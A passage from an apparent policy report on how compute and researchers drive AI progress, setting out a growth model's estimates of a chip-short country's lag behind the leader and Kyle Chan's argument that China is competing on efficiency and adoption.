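
The second equation has no term for researchers, human or automated. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple, and they acknowledge that this is disputable. They tested the first equation on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families, each with several sizes built using the same methods. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, but this can't show whether researchers matter for discovering new methods.

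In the model, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips would progress just as fast as the leader if its stock grew at the same rate, because the leader's extra experiments run into harder problems. It would stay a fixed time behind, about 20 months if compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the country copies nothing. That is at least twice China's measured lag.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version with human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assuming that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same weights, a country with a seventh of the chips and 20% more researchers would be 16 months behind instead of 20.

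A country could offset part of a slowdown in compute growth by hiring researchers faster. If its compute grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, its progress would slow by 42% with research staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, but by only 26% with staff growing 2.6-fold. Hiring can't make up the whole loss, because training compute also raises capability directly.

If automated researchers also matter, assuming that only compute matters understates the disadvantage of a country short of chips. That country would have fewer chips to run automated researchers on, and the leader's automated researchers could speed up its progress even if its compute grew slowly.

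Progress that sped up without faster growth in compute would count against the assumption. METR thinks growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is some evidence of this. But Anthropic's research compute has also grown quickly, and in the model, research compute drives algorithmic progress.

### Efficiency and adoption

Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues that China is pursuing several goals in AI, not only the most capable models. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, both the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress, including making models cheaper to run and getting companies and public services to use them.

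In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan acknowledged that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, between four and five times as much per year.

Chan's argument depends on a country being able to gain most of what AI offers with models some months behind the best. This is plausible for factories and hospitals, which gain more from a cheap model that works well than from a slightly better one they can't afford. But adoption also requires chips to run the models, so China would have to offset its shortage by making models that need much less computing power. If AI soon automates research, a lead of a few months could also grow into a large difference in what the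 models can do. Chan's argument would be much weaker if Chinese companies started paying much more for American models because the cheaper Chinese ones couldn't do the work.
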